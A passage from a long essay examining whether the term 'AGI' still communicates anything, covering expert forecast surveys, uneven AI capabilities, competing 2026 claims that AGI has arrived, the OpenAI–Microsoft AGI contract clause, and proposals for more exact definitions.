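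Distance helps only if the cloud is small compared with how far away it is. If the towers stood 1,000 units apart, the hiker, 1,000 units away, would see them 45 degrees apart. Capability has no unit of distance, so it is hard to say whether the cloud of AGI definitions was ever small in this sense. Nobody can measure how far a spam filter is from a machine that learns like a teenager, or how far that machine is from one with worries and feelings.

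Distance here means distance in capability, not in time. Toner makes this distinction in a footnote about "superintelligence", which roughly means AI far smarter than people. She thinks the word still works because superintelligence is far from today's AI in "concept-space", and adds that nobody knows how far away it is in time. Two researchers in 2005 could therefore agree that AGI was far beyond any existing program even if one expected it in 15 years and the other in 200.

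In an online discussion about AGI, one commenter used the similar analogy of a planned holiday in New York. Travellers who live far away can easily agree to buy plane tickets, and don't much care which airport they fly to. As the holiday gets closer, they have to decide whether they meant the city or the state, then Brooklyn or Broadway, then which theatre, which show and which seats. Once they are in Times Square, "Let's go to New York" doesn't help them decide where to go.

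This comparison helps show which decisions can wait. Suppose the travellers live in Madrid, and one wants to see a musical while another wants to see Niagara Falls, which is also in New York State but about 300 miles from Broadway. They can start saving money and book a week off work without noticing the difference. But if the musical sells out six months ahead, somebody has to choose a show while they are still in Madrid.

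The same commenter concluded that AGI must be close because people now argue so much about whether it has arrived, but that doesn't follow. Another commenter parodied the inference by pointing out that Christians disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, which is no evidence that it is about to happen. People can disagree about whether AGI has arrived because it is close or because they never meant the same thing by the term. Toner doesn't need this inference, because she compares what current systems can do with the definitions.

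### When the word names a goal

Toner thinks AGI stopped being a useful term as early as 2022, because she sees the contrast with narrow systems as its original point. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, was well below human level in most ways, but it could write a poem, explain a tax rule and correct a computer program. After that, a listener could no longer work out what "AGI" meant from "not narrow" alone.

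But people also used the word to name something they were trying to build. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, quote DeepMind's long-term aim "to solve intelligence" by developing more general problem-solving systems, "known as artificial general intelligence". They also quote OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines the company's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

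A goal has to do more than point away from the present. A laboratory with a fixed budget must decide which projects to pay for, and *Unsocial Intelligence* describes several choices that depend on what its managers take AGI to be:

- **Bodies.** Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, proposed that a machine should be able to walk into an average American home and make coffee. A laboratory that accepts this test needs roboticists. One that counts only cognitive tasks doesn't.
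- **Human-like processes.** Some definitions require a machine to think as people do, or to be conscious. Others look only at results. The computer scientist Rich Sutton observed that time researchers spend on building in human-like processes is time they don't spend on general methods that exploit computing power.
- **Money.** Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. A machine could do this without being able to teach a child to read.

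Blili-Hamelin and colleagues develop the objection in a 2025 paper, arguing that the word creates an "illusion of consensus": people assume they share a goal because they share a name for it, and so never discuss what the goal should be. Incentives or luck can then determine the goal. In the 2010s, for example, neural networks returned to favour partly because chips that suited them were widely available. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this kind of process a "goal lottery", and think OpenAI's emphasis on economic value may be another case, since it suits a company's incentives better than science or society.

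They also describe a "generality debt", by analogy with shortcuts in software that programmers have to fix later. A team that promises a general system can put off deciding what the system must do well. A team building a program to read X-rays would have to ask radiologists which mistakes are dangerous. With a general system, the team may not ask until a hospital wants to buy it.

This is a good objection to the claim that the word did nothing but point, but it is weaker as evidence of harm. The paper argues for a position and doesn't compare research under the name "AGI" with research under more specific names. A company that needs revenue might have concentrated on economically valuable work anyway. Most of the paper's examples of careless talk about AGI come from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT appeared, so they don't show that the word misled people in 2005.

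An even better defence of the early researchers is that they knew they disagreed about what AGI was, and said so, which left little false consensus to mislead them. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to contested concepts as such. They cite an argument that disputes about the meaning of privacy are useful because they let the concept adapt to new technology. In slides for the same paper, they say that contested ideas are a problem only when people ignore the tensions. By that standard, the trouble began when the word spread from a small group who argued about its meaning to journalists, investors and customers who assumed the meaning was settled.

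The charter raises a different difficulty. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In 2018 no project was that close to meeting any definition of AGI, so Toner can correctly say that no decision depended on the definition at the time. But OpenAI had made a promise that somebody would have to interpret later, like travellers who agree to split the cost of "the New York trip" before finding out that one of them means Niagara Falls.

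OpenAI and Microsoft seem to have wanted a more exact definition of AGI when money depended on it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite press reports that the companies agreed in 2023 to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

### Two questions, 69 years apart

Forecasts are the best evidence that definitions could matter even when machines were far from meeting any of them. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in similar venues. The surveys include two nearly identical questions.

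One question concerns "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns "full automation of labour", which exists when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both ask respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

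Since an occupation is made up of tasks, a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. Respondents nevertheless put the two events decades apart in every round:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap | Wait for occupations divided by wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
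| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the original report on the 2016 round, gave 122 years for full automation, which would be 2138. AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results were published. The two dates were reported by the Hungarian business site Portfolio in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Only about 10 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented.

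Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance by 2035. To get these dates, the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and find the year in which the average reaches 50 per cent. Reports often call the results medians, though they aren't the middle answers in a list. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement. These judgements affect very late dates most. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the latest of these was usually 50 years away, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

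A child born in 2016 would be 45 in 2061 and 120 in 2136. Anyone using the survey to advise her on a career or plan pensions for her generation would have needed to know which question a date answered. Yet in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts gave 2059 as its headline forecast for high-level machine intelligence and admitted that it had "biasedly" left out the answers about full automation.

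The last column of the table fits Toner's picture surprisingly well. In 2016 the wait for every occupation was 2.7 times as long as the wait for every task. By the end of 2024, with the nearer event 18 years away, it was 4.1 times as long. The gap had shrunk in years but grown in proportion to the distance, as it would for someone approaching two towers, one behind the other. But the gap was never small, since even in 2016 it was longer than the wait for the nearer event.

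### Definition or wording?

If machines that could do every task could also do every job, the two definitions describe almost the same event. The gap then comes from people giving inconsistent answers to differently worded questions, so better definitions might not help.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they mention differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People who answered the question about occupations had first considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" did not.

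In a preprint of the article, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two further explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or, despite the instructions, they may have predicted when employers would use the machines. The answers about which jobs will be automated last count somewhat against the explanation from physical work. The most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and healthcare with 56. But people who work in computing may find it easier to think of reasons why computing is hard.

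The format of a question also affects the date people forecast, even when the definition stays the same. In 2023, people who estimated the probability of high-level machine intelligence by fixed years put it 34 years away, while people who estimated the year for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. That 17-year difference is only about a quarter of the 69-year gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations.

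These respondents had a written definition in front of them. Asking an expert when "AGI" will arrive without defining it adds another source of error, because the expert has to choose a definition and the asker may not notice. Even *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of the field, describes high-level machine intelligence in these surveys as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That definition comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who used the same term, and it is a much lower standard than doing every task better and more cheaply.

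The respondents, too, showed some sign of an illusion of consensus. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would exist. Forty-four per cent said "not much" and only 10 per cent said "a lot", although the forecasts varied widely.

Toner could reply that few decisions in 2016 depended on whether the date was 2061 or 2136. Governments weren't planning for either. The difference would also have been smaller for anyone preparing for an early arrival. In 2023 the average forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and of full automation by 2037, a gap of 10 years instead of 69. This is a fair reply about governments, but it doesn't apply to researchers and donors who were already deciding how urgently to work on the risks of AGI, because they needed some idea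 of how much time they had.

Forecasters now usually write longer definitions. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions for a "weakly general" system and for a more demanding one, which must also assemble a model car from instructions. Its users have consistently expected the demanding system to arrive several years after the weaker one. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and successful forecasters about the timing of a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Putting their answers on one chart with the dates from AI Impacts would wrongly treat both as forecasts of AGI.

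### Would the definitions arrive together?

Long before the term "AGI" became popular, roboticists had a reason to doubt that machines would meet every human standard at about the same time. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He argued that animals have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us even though they are extremely complex. Abstract reasoning is recent, and feels hard because we are not very good at it.

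If Moravec was right, machines could meet a definition of AGI that covers only cognitive tasks decades before they meet one that includes work in mines and factories. A child's development would be a poor guide to the order in which machines gain abilities, because children can walk across a cluttered room long before they can do algebra.

The AI researchers in the 2023 survey also expected tasks to become feasible at widely different times, though not exactly in Moravec's order. They gave 33 of the 39 tasks on the list, including folding laundry, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected it to take 17 years before AI could wire a new house, 22 before it could prove publishable theorems, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. On these forecasts, a machine that could do "most" of the list would arrive many years before one that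 could do all of it.

The best reply to Moravec's observation is probably that it was mainly about programs people had written for one job at a time, while Goertzel and others hoped to build a machine that could learn almost anything. Such a machine might find plumbing harder than law, but it could learn both without waiting for researchers to invent a new method for each. People who expected AI systems to take over AI research had another reason to think the remaining gaps would close quickly. In 2023 the median respondent thought this argument had about an even chance of being broadly right: once AI does nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years.

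It was therefore reasonable to expect machines to meet the different definitions of AGI at about the same time, but only on the theory that the abilities involved would develop together. Learning, reasoning, working and moving about normally occur together in people, but nobody had seen a machine that combined them, and the uneven abilities of current systems have made the theory look less likely.

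Toner doesn't need this premise for her main claim about the past. Physicists never expected rest mass and relativistic mass to separate, but even if they had, their agreement about existing cases would have been just as useful. Similarly, two people in 2005 could know that one of them cared about factory work and the other about learning, and expect machines to master the two 50 years apart. They could still agree that a spam filter did neither.

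A narrower version of the argument holds. While every machine failed every definition of "AGI", people could use the term to contrast the machines they imagined with the ones they had. They could also rely on any statement that was true under all the definitions, such as "AGI would have to do far more than play chess". But "AGI will arrive by 2060" could be true under one definition and false under another, however far away both were. Distance also didn't make the fuzziness harmless in a research goal once people stopped asking each other what they meant by it, or in a promise like OpenAI's, which would eventually require somebody to say how close a rival was to AGI and under which definition.

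## Why the same fuzziness causes trouble near the boundary

In 2023, AI researchers expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before they could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Electricians were still wiring new houses on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers.

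A computer has checked the proof, though VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still set the agenda for such work and supply the initial strategies. AI researchers call a system with this kind of profile jagged, meaning it is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Toner thinks jaggedness is why definitions of AGI that once classified every machine the same way no longer do.

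### Uneven abilities

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. By the company's figures, it solved 97.6 per cent of FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve, but only 72.6 per cent of OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) lists both scores. The percentages aren't directly comparable, since one test may be harder than the other. The profile is jagged because few people could do any of the mathematics, while millions use computers all day at work.

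*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from Ethan Mollick's newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a different sort of unevenness in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to find an unsolved problem in his field and write a paper about it. It chose company registration fees, found public data, and estimated that new registrations in Colorado rose by about 17 per cent when the state cut its fee from $50 to $1. On a first read, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis for every criticism and never cut anything.

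To see how jaggedness affects definitions, suppose a skilled person scores 100 points in each of five abilities, and a machine gains ten points a year in each. The machine now scores 160 in mathematics, 130 in programming, 110 in office work, 80 in writing and 40 in household repairs, for an average of 104. A second machine improves at the same rate but scores 104 in all five.

| What a definition requires | When the jagged machine meets it | When the even machine meets it |
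|---|---|---|
| Human level in at least one ability | 6 years ago | 5 months ago |
| Human level in most abilities | 1 year ago | 5 months ago |
| Human level on average | 5 months ago | 5 months ago |
| Human level in every ability | 6 years from now | 5 months ago |

The even machine meets all four definitions in the same month. The jagged one takes 12 years to meet them all, although it has the same average and improves just as fast.

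The method of averaging matters too. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 20 others proposed a score based on ten cognitive abilities, each worth at most ten points, so that strength in mathematics can't make up for a poor memory. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100. It was near the human level in knowledge and mathematics but far below it in memory and speed. Capping the jagged machine's abilities at 100 in the same way lowers its average from 104 to 84.

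### Two scores for one model

François Chollet's definition has also run into trouble. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, "as efficiently as a human can". Its test of this, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1 per cent.

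In September, Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness, which is the software that connects the model to the game. With ARC Prize's standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations.

People remember what they were thinking, which is a reason to prefer the higher score. But ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its notes, and only the standard harness treats every company's models alike. The two scores are easy to mix up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent an earlier OpenAI model scored on the standard harness. The like-for-like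 rise, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent, is still very large.

"As efficiently as a human" also has several meanings, and nobody had to choose between them when machines failed on all of them. With the OpenAI features, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels. But its runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game attempted. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher quoted in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, thinks a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to read the entire internet first. So Astra is more efficient than people in moves, but less efficient in money or prior reading.

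ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. When ARC Prize launched the test, it said a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. The games in the test also have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life.

### Who says AGI is here

Others were less cautious. In April 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that OpenAI's o3 model was AGI, on the grounds that he knew it when he saw it. That month o3 scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles on which the average person scores 60. Toner mentions another claim in December 2025. The same month, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, called them a "dress rehearsal" for AGI (Axios, *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025).

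In February 2026, four academics argued in the journal *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. The next month Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved, though R&D World points out that his definition was modest. He meant an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

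Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, still spoke of AGI in the future tense that spring. At Astra's launch on 3 September, he welcomed the public to "the AGI era", and he told an interviewer that he personally thought "we're there". Three days later Huang announced again that AGI had arrived, this time without the viral app. AGI Society observes that neither man defined the term.

Marcus complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus is right about the definitions, but Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of moving the goalposts himself. He had helped write the ten-ability definition, then switched to ten tasks from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. One task is to write a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which very few people could do.

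Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term "AGI", told Musser that Astra only does faster what he could do on his own. That is an odd objection, since AGI is supposed to match people, but he also thinks Astra lacks a creative spark. In November Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. He uses "AGI" to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer.

By late November 2026, the position was roughly this:

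| Definition | What would show that a system meets it | Best evidence | Who says what |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system can do a wide range of tasks (the novelist Robin Sloan) | Competence at many unrelated tasks | Ordinary chatbots write, translate and program | Met, according to Sloan and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google |
| Broad ability, with expert performance in several fields (the *Nature* article) | Olympiad medals and doctoral-level problem-solving | Models can do both, and one has since helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Met, according to the article; Marcus disagrees |
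| Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Human-level learning in many unfamiliar settings | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 | Not shown, according to ARC Prize |
| Matching the median skilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks (Google DeepMind) | Comparisons with skilled workers across a long list of tasks | Fable 5.2's strong but bloated research paper | Not met in spring 2026, according to Todd; "almost", by Mollick's similar standard |
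| Every human cognitive capability (Demis Hassabis) | No cognitive task at which people remain clearly better | Models still lack judgement about what to cut from a paper | Not met; in early 2026 Hassabis said AGI could arrive in five years |
| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Employers preferring the AI for almost any job | Good results on some professional tasks, but not on most jobs | Not met in spring 2026, according to Todd; Brockman says AGI is here but not by which definition |

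The verdicts follow the pattern of the invented machine. Systems have the best claim to meeting the definitions that require breadth, or brilliance in some fields. People dispute whether any system meets the definitions that use the word "most", and hardly anyone thinks a system has met the one that covers everything.

In *AI #195*, a weekly survey of AI news, Zvi considered it possible in November that AIs capable of all remote work would arrive within a year. If they did, the time between meeting the loosest definition of AGI and meeting OpenAI's would have been short by historical standards, but people would still have had to talk to each other during it.

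### The machines or the word?

Some of these disagreements are about what the systems can do, and others are about what deserves to be called AGI. The argument over the *Nature* article includes many of both kinds.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) judge machines by increasingly demanding evidence, much as we judge people. Johnson's summary for the University of California describes three tiers: holding an adequate conversation, performing at an expert level in several fields, and making revolutionary discoveries. Chen and colleagues think today's best models meet the first two tiers, and that the third is too much to ask because few humans meet it.

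Marcus and two co-authors replied in *Nature* and at greater length in Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They make three main complaints about the systems:

- **Brittleness.** In medical studies, models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes to the data.
- **Misplaced confidence.** When models and people rated the reliability of news sources, they often reached the same verdicts. But where evidence was thin, people tended to hold back and models didn't.
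- **Dependence on people.** Models lack lasting goals of their own and rely on humans to set tasks and correct mistakes.

Experiments can confirm or overturn all three, and newer models may already have changed the answers. The reply also plays down AI's successes in mathematics, partly because some of the problems AI had solved were obscure rather than deep, an objection that wouldn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

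But Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that behaviour alone can't show whether a system has the processes that make up intelligence. No test result would answer that argument, so they could still call next year's model a sophisticated approximation even if it passed every reliability test. Equally, Chen and colleagues could accept every complaint about brittleness and overconfidence and still call the models generally intelligent, since clever people can have these faults too.

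Their remaining objection is that claims like Chen's depend on weakening a definition that had been "broadly stable" for years. That is hard to reconcile with the early history of the term, when even contributors to the same book disagreed about what it meant. They cite Legg and Hutter's formula as an example of the original standard, but that formula is the kind of behavioural measure they object to, because it counts only the rewards an agent earns and not how it earns them.

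Three of their five main points are about the systems, and two are about what should count as AGI. Experiments on brittleness, confidence and dependence could bring the two sides much closer together, but the sides might still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues, points out that the article slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The change matters because readers who hear that AGI has arrived may think of the definition in OpenAI's charter and conclude that machines can do most jobs, which Olympiad medals don't show.

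### The AGI clause

Academics can leave such a dispute open indefinitely, but that was harder for OpenAI and Microsoft because they had put AGI in a contract.

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. Under their agreement, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI, and Microsoft would then lose access to its later technology. This must have seemed a remote possibility in 2019. By August 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and was reportedly pressing to remove the clause (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). OpenAI now stood to gain from a definition of AGI that its systems would meet early, while Microsoft stood to gain from one they would meet late or never.

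The reported 2023 agreement to require systems capable of generating $100 billion in profits looks like an attempt to fix this. The companies didn't publish it; Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* attributes the figure to leaked documents. A sum of money is more exact than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure generality. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and nobody thinks its advertising software is AGI. Judging whether a system is "capable of generating" that much also requires a forecast, so the parties could still have disagreed.

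Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, seems to have been careful about the definition. He said he didn't expect "AGI as defined, at least by us in our contract" to arrive anytime soon, and dismissed self-declared AGI as "benchmark hacking". According to a *Wired* report that Goldman cites, OpenAI staff debated whether publishing a paper on how to measure AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. If so, the contract's AGI clause was beginning to affect which research staff felt free to publish.

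In October 2025 the companies announced new terms. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but would lose access to OpenAI's confidential research methods when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel's decision. The announcement didn't include the experts' names or the definition they should use. A panel with Marcus on it might have reached a different verdict about the same system from one with Chen.

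*Why there is no AGI*, by natlikethat, reports that on 27 April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI clause with a fixed date in 2032. The date is unrelated to what machines can do, but lawyers for both companies can agree on when it arrives.

Four months later, Brockman said that AGI was here. If the earlier terms had still applied, his remark would have raised the awkward question of why OpenAI hadn't formally declared it. His interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* called the definition "a fraught thing" for the company and was glad they no longer had to worry about the contract. Brockman said that people at OpenAI had once expected AGI to arrive at a moment everyone would agree on, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

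### Executives who dropped the word

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he had always disliked the term, and his sister Daniela, the company's president, called it outdated. Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce described it as marketing "hypnosis".

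These executives may have been making Toner's point, but others suspected worse motives. Goldman links the retreat to OpenAI's GPT-5, which had disappointed many people that month. Gizmodo's explanation is that language models can't reach AGI. Max Tegmark, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, thinks Altman wanted to avoid regulation, and compared him to a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Sloan suspects the industry of denying that AGI has arrived so it can keep raising money to build it.

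There are equally good reasons to suspect people who say AGI has arrived. TechSpot (2026) wrote that Huang sounded like someone trying to sell more chips, and The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution on the same day.

One reader of Toner's essay blamed motive rather than vagueness. He remembered AGI having a fairly standard meaning a decade ago, until people with something to gain began stretching it. I would not be surprised if some of them did, but both explanations can be true.

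Nobody can check the claim "AGI has arrived" until the speaker defines AGI, whereas a buyer can check a car dealer's lie about mileage against the records. Commercial motives help explain who makes such claims, and the fuzziness explains how those people avoid being proved wrong. This is the one use of vagueness that Lanius accepted, and it helps only the speaker. Commercial motives can't explain why Chen and Marcus disagree, since neither sells chips.

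### The case for keeping it

Sloan (2026), in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)*, defends the term "AGI" by reading it plainly, with the emphasis on "general". Earlier landmark systems each did one thing, whereas language models do many. He dates AGI to 2020, when OpenAI researchers showed that GPT-3 could beat specialised systems at a wide range of language tasks. He imagines visiting those researchers with a laptop connected to the models of 2026, and has no doubt they would call these models AGI.

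They might well have, but in 2020 they had never needed to decide whether a machine with such uneven abilities would count. Their first reaction wouldn't settle it, just as asking people in 1950 what "mother" meant wouldn't have settled which woman the California court should choose.

If everyone adopted Sloan's reading of "AGI", the misunderstandings would largely stop, but the word would become much less useful because it would cover every major chatbot. Sloan doesn't mind, since he wants people to stop waiting for AGI and ask what to do with the systems they have. But anyone discussing machines that could replace most workers would need another word.

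Fuzziness causes less trouble when the term is used more loosely. "AGI-pilled" only has to convey a rough expectation, though Goldman found that some people use it to mean believing that AGI is imminent and others to mean believing that models will keep improving. Plenty of people believe only the second.

### Misleading, or just less informative?

In Parikh's library, a word shortens a search if the chance that the right item is in the listener's group exceeds that group's share of all the items. We can apply this rule to AGI with a hypothetical list of 100 systems: 60 narrow ones, 30 of today's broad but jagged models, and 10 imagined systems that could do any job. A loose listener counts the last two groups as AGI, 40 systems in all, while a strict listener counts only the 10 imagined ones. The speaker has one system in mind, and is equally likely to mean any that fits her description.

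| Speaker | Listener | Chance that the system is in the listener's group | The group's share of the list | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 1 | 0.1 | 90% shorter |
| Strict | Loose | 1 | 0.4 | 60% shorter |
| Loose | Loose | 1 | 0.4 | 60% shorter |
| Loose | Strict | 0.25 | 0.1 | 15% shorter |
| Loose, and says that AGI has arrived | Strict | 0 | 0.1 | 10% longer |

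The 30 jagged models didn't exist in 2005, so both listeners would have picked out the same ten systems from a list of 70. The word "AGI" would have shortened the search by 86 per cent whoever was speaking. It usually still shortens the search now, but often by less.

It misleads only in the last row, where the speaker means an existing model and the listener considers only imaginary ones. The numbers are invented, and definitions that differ in kind, such as Chollet's and OpenAI's, could produce more rows like it. The rule also counts only wasted time and leaves out other harms. For example, a student who hears that AGI has arrived, and takes this to mean that machines can do any job, may drop out of an accountancy course.

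As with Bob and the blue books, though, the word misleads people only if they don't know that others use it differently. Investors seem to know. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the stock market didn't react to Huang's announcement. Traders may have already taken Astra into account, but they evidently didn't think they could learn much more from his choice of word.

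Toner calls AGI "an actively anti-helpful word". That seems too strong for conversations between specialists, who can ask each other what they mean, but about right for announcements to the public. According to Todd, only about 10 per cent of the public know what the letters stand for. The rest are unlikely to know that experts disagree about what counts as AGI, and they may have seen the term mainly in articles like Roytburg's, which introduces AGI as a technology that people once imagined would both destroy and enrich civilisation.

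## What to do with a word that has stopped communicating

Newspaper readers can't ask Brockman or Huang what they mean by "AGI", so people who make announcements about it have to prevent misunderstandings themselves. They could define the word exactly, avoid it during a conversation, name a more specific milestone instead, or stop using it altogether.

### An exact definition

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle, called the first remedy explication. It means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one that suits a stated purpose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to explain, with examples, which uses of the old concept need replacing. Carnap then judged the new concept by four standards, all of them matters of degree:

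- similarity: it can take over the intended uses of the old one
- exactness: it has clear rules, if possible within a clear and exact language
- fruitfulness: it helps people state general laws or connect the subject to theories that already work
- simplicity: it is no more complicated than the other three standards require

The standard of similarity allows large changes. People once counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped because a category without whales was more useful to them. An explication can change how a word applies even to its clear cases if the result is useful enough, whereas a sharpening has to leave those cases as they are.

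In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a more exact definition of "AGI" in *Levels of AGI*. They separated how well a system performs from how many things it can do, as Aguilera Briones (2026) explains in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. They put the best language models of the time at the first level, "Emerging AGI". No public system had reached "Competent AGI", the level closest to what most people had meant by the term.

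Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went further. This is the ten-ability score that Bengio and Marcus helped to write. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted tests for people to AI systems and gave each ability ten points:

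| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

By Carnap's standards this is an improvement on one-line definitions. It keeps the comparison with people and the emphasis on breadth. It is also fruitful, since developers can see from the row of zeros for storing memories what to work on. The totals look more exact than they are, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than supply a fixed test, and expect different graders to reach different scores.

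The total also depends on how much each ability counts. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed while remembering nothing between sessions. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20 per cent each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to 44.

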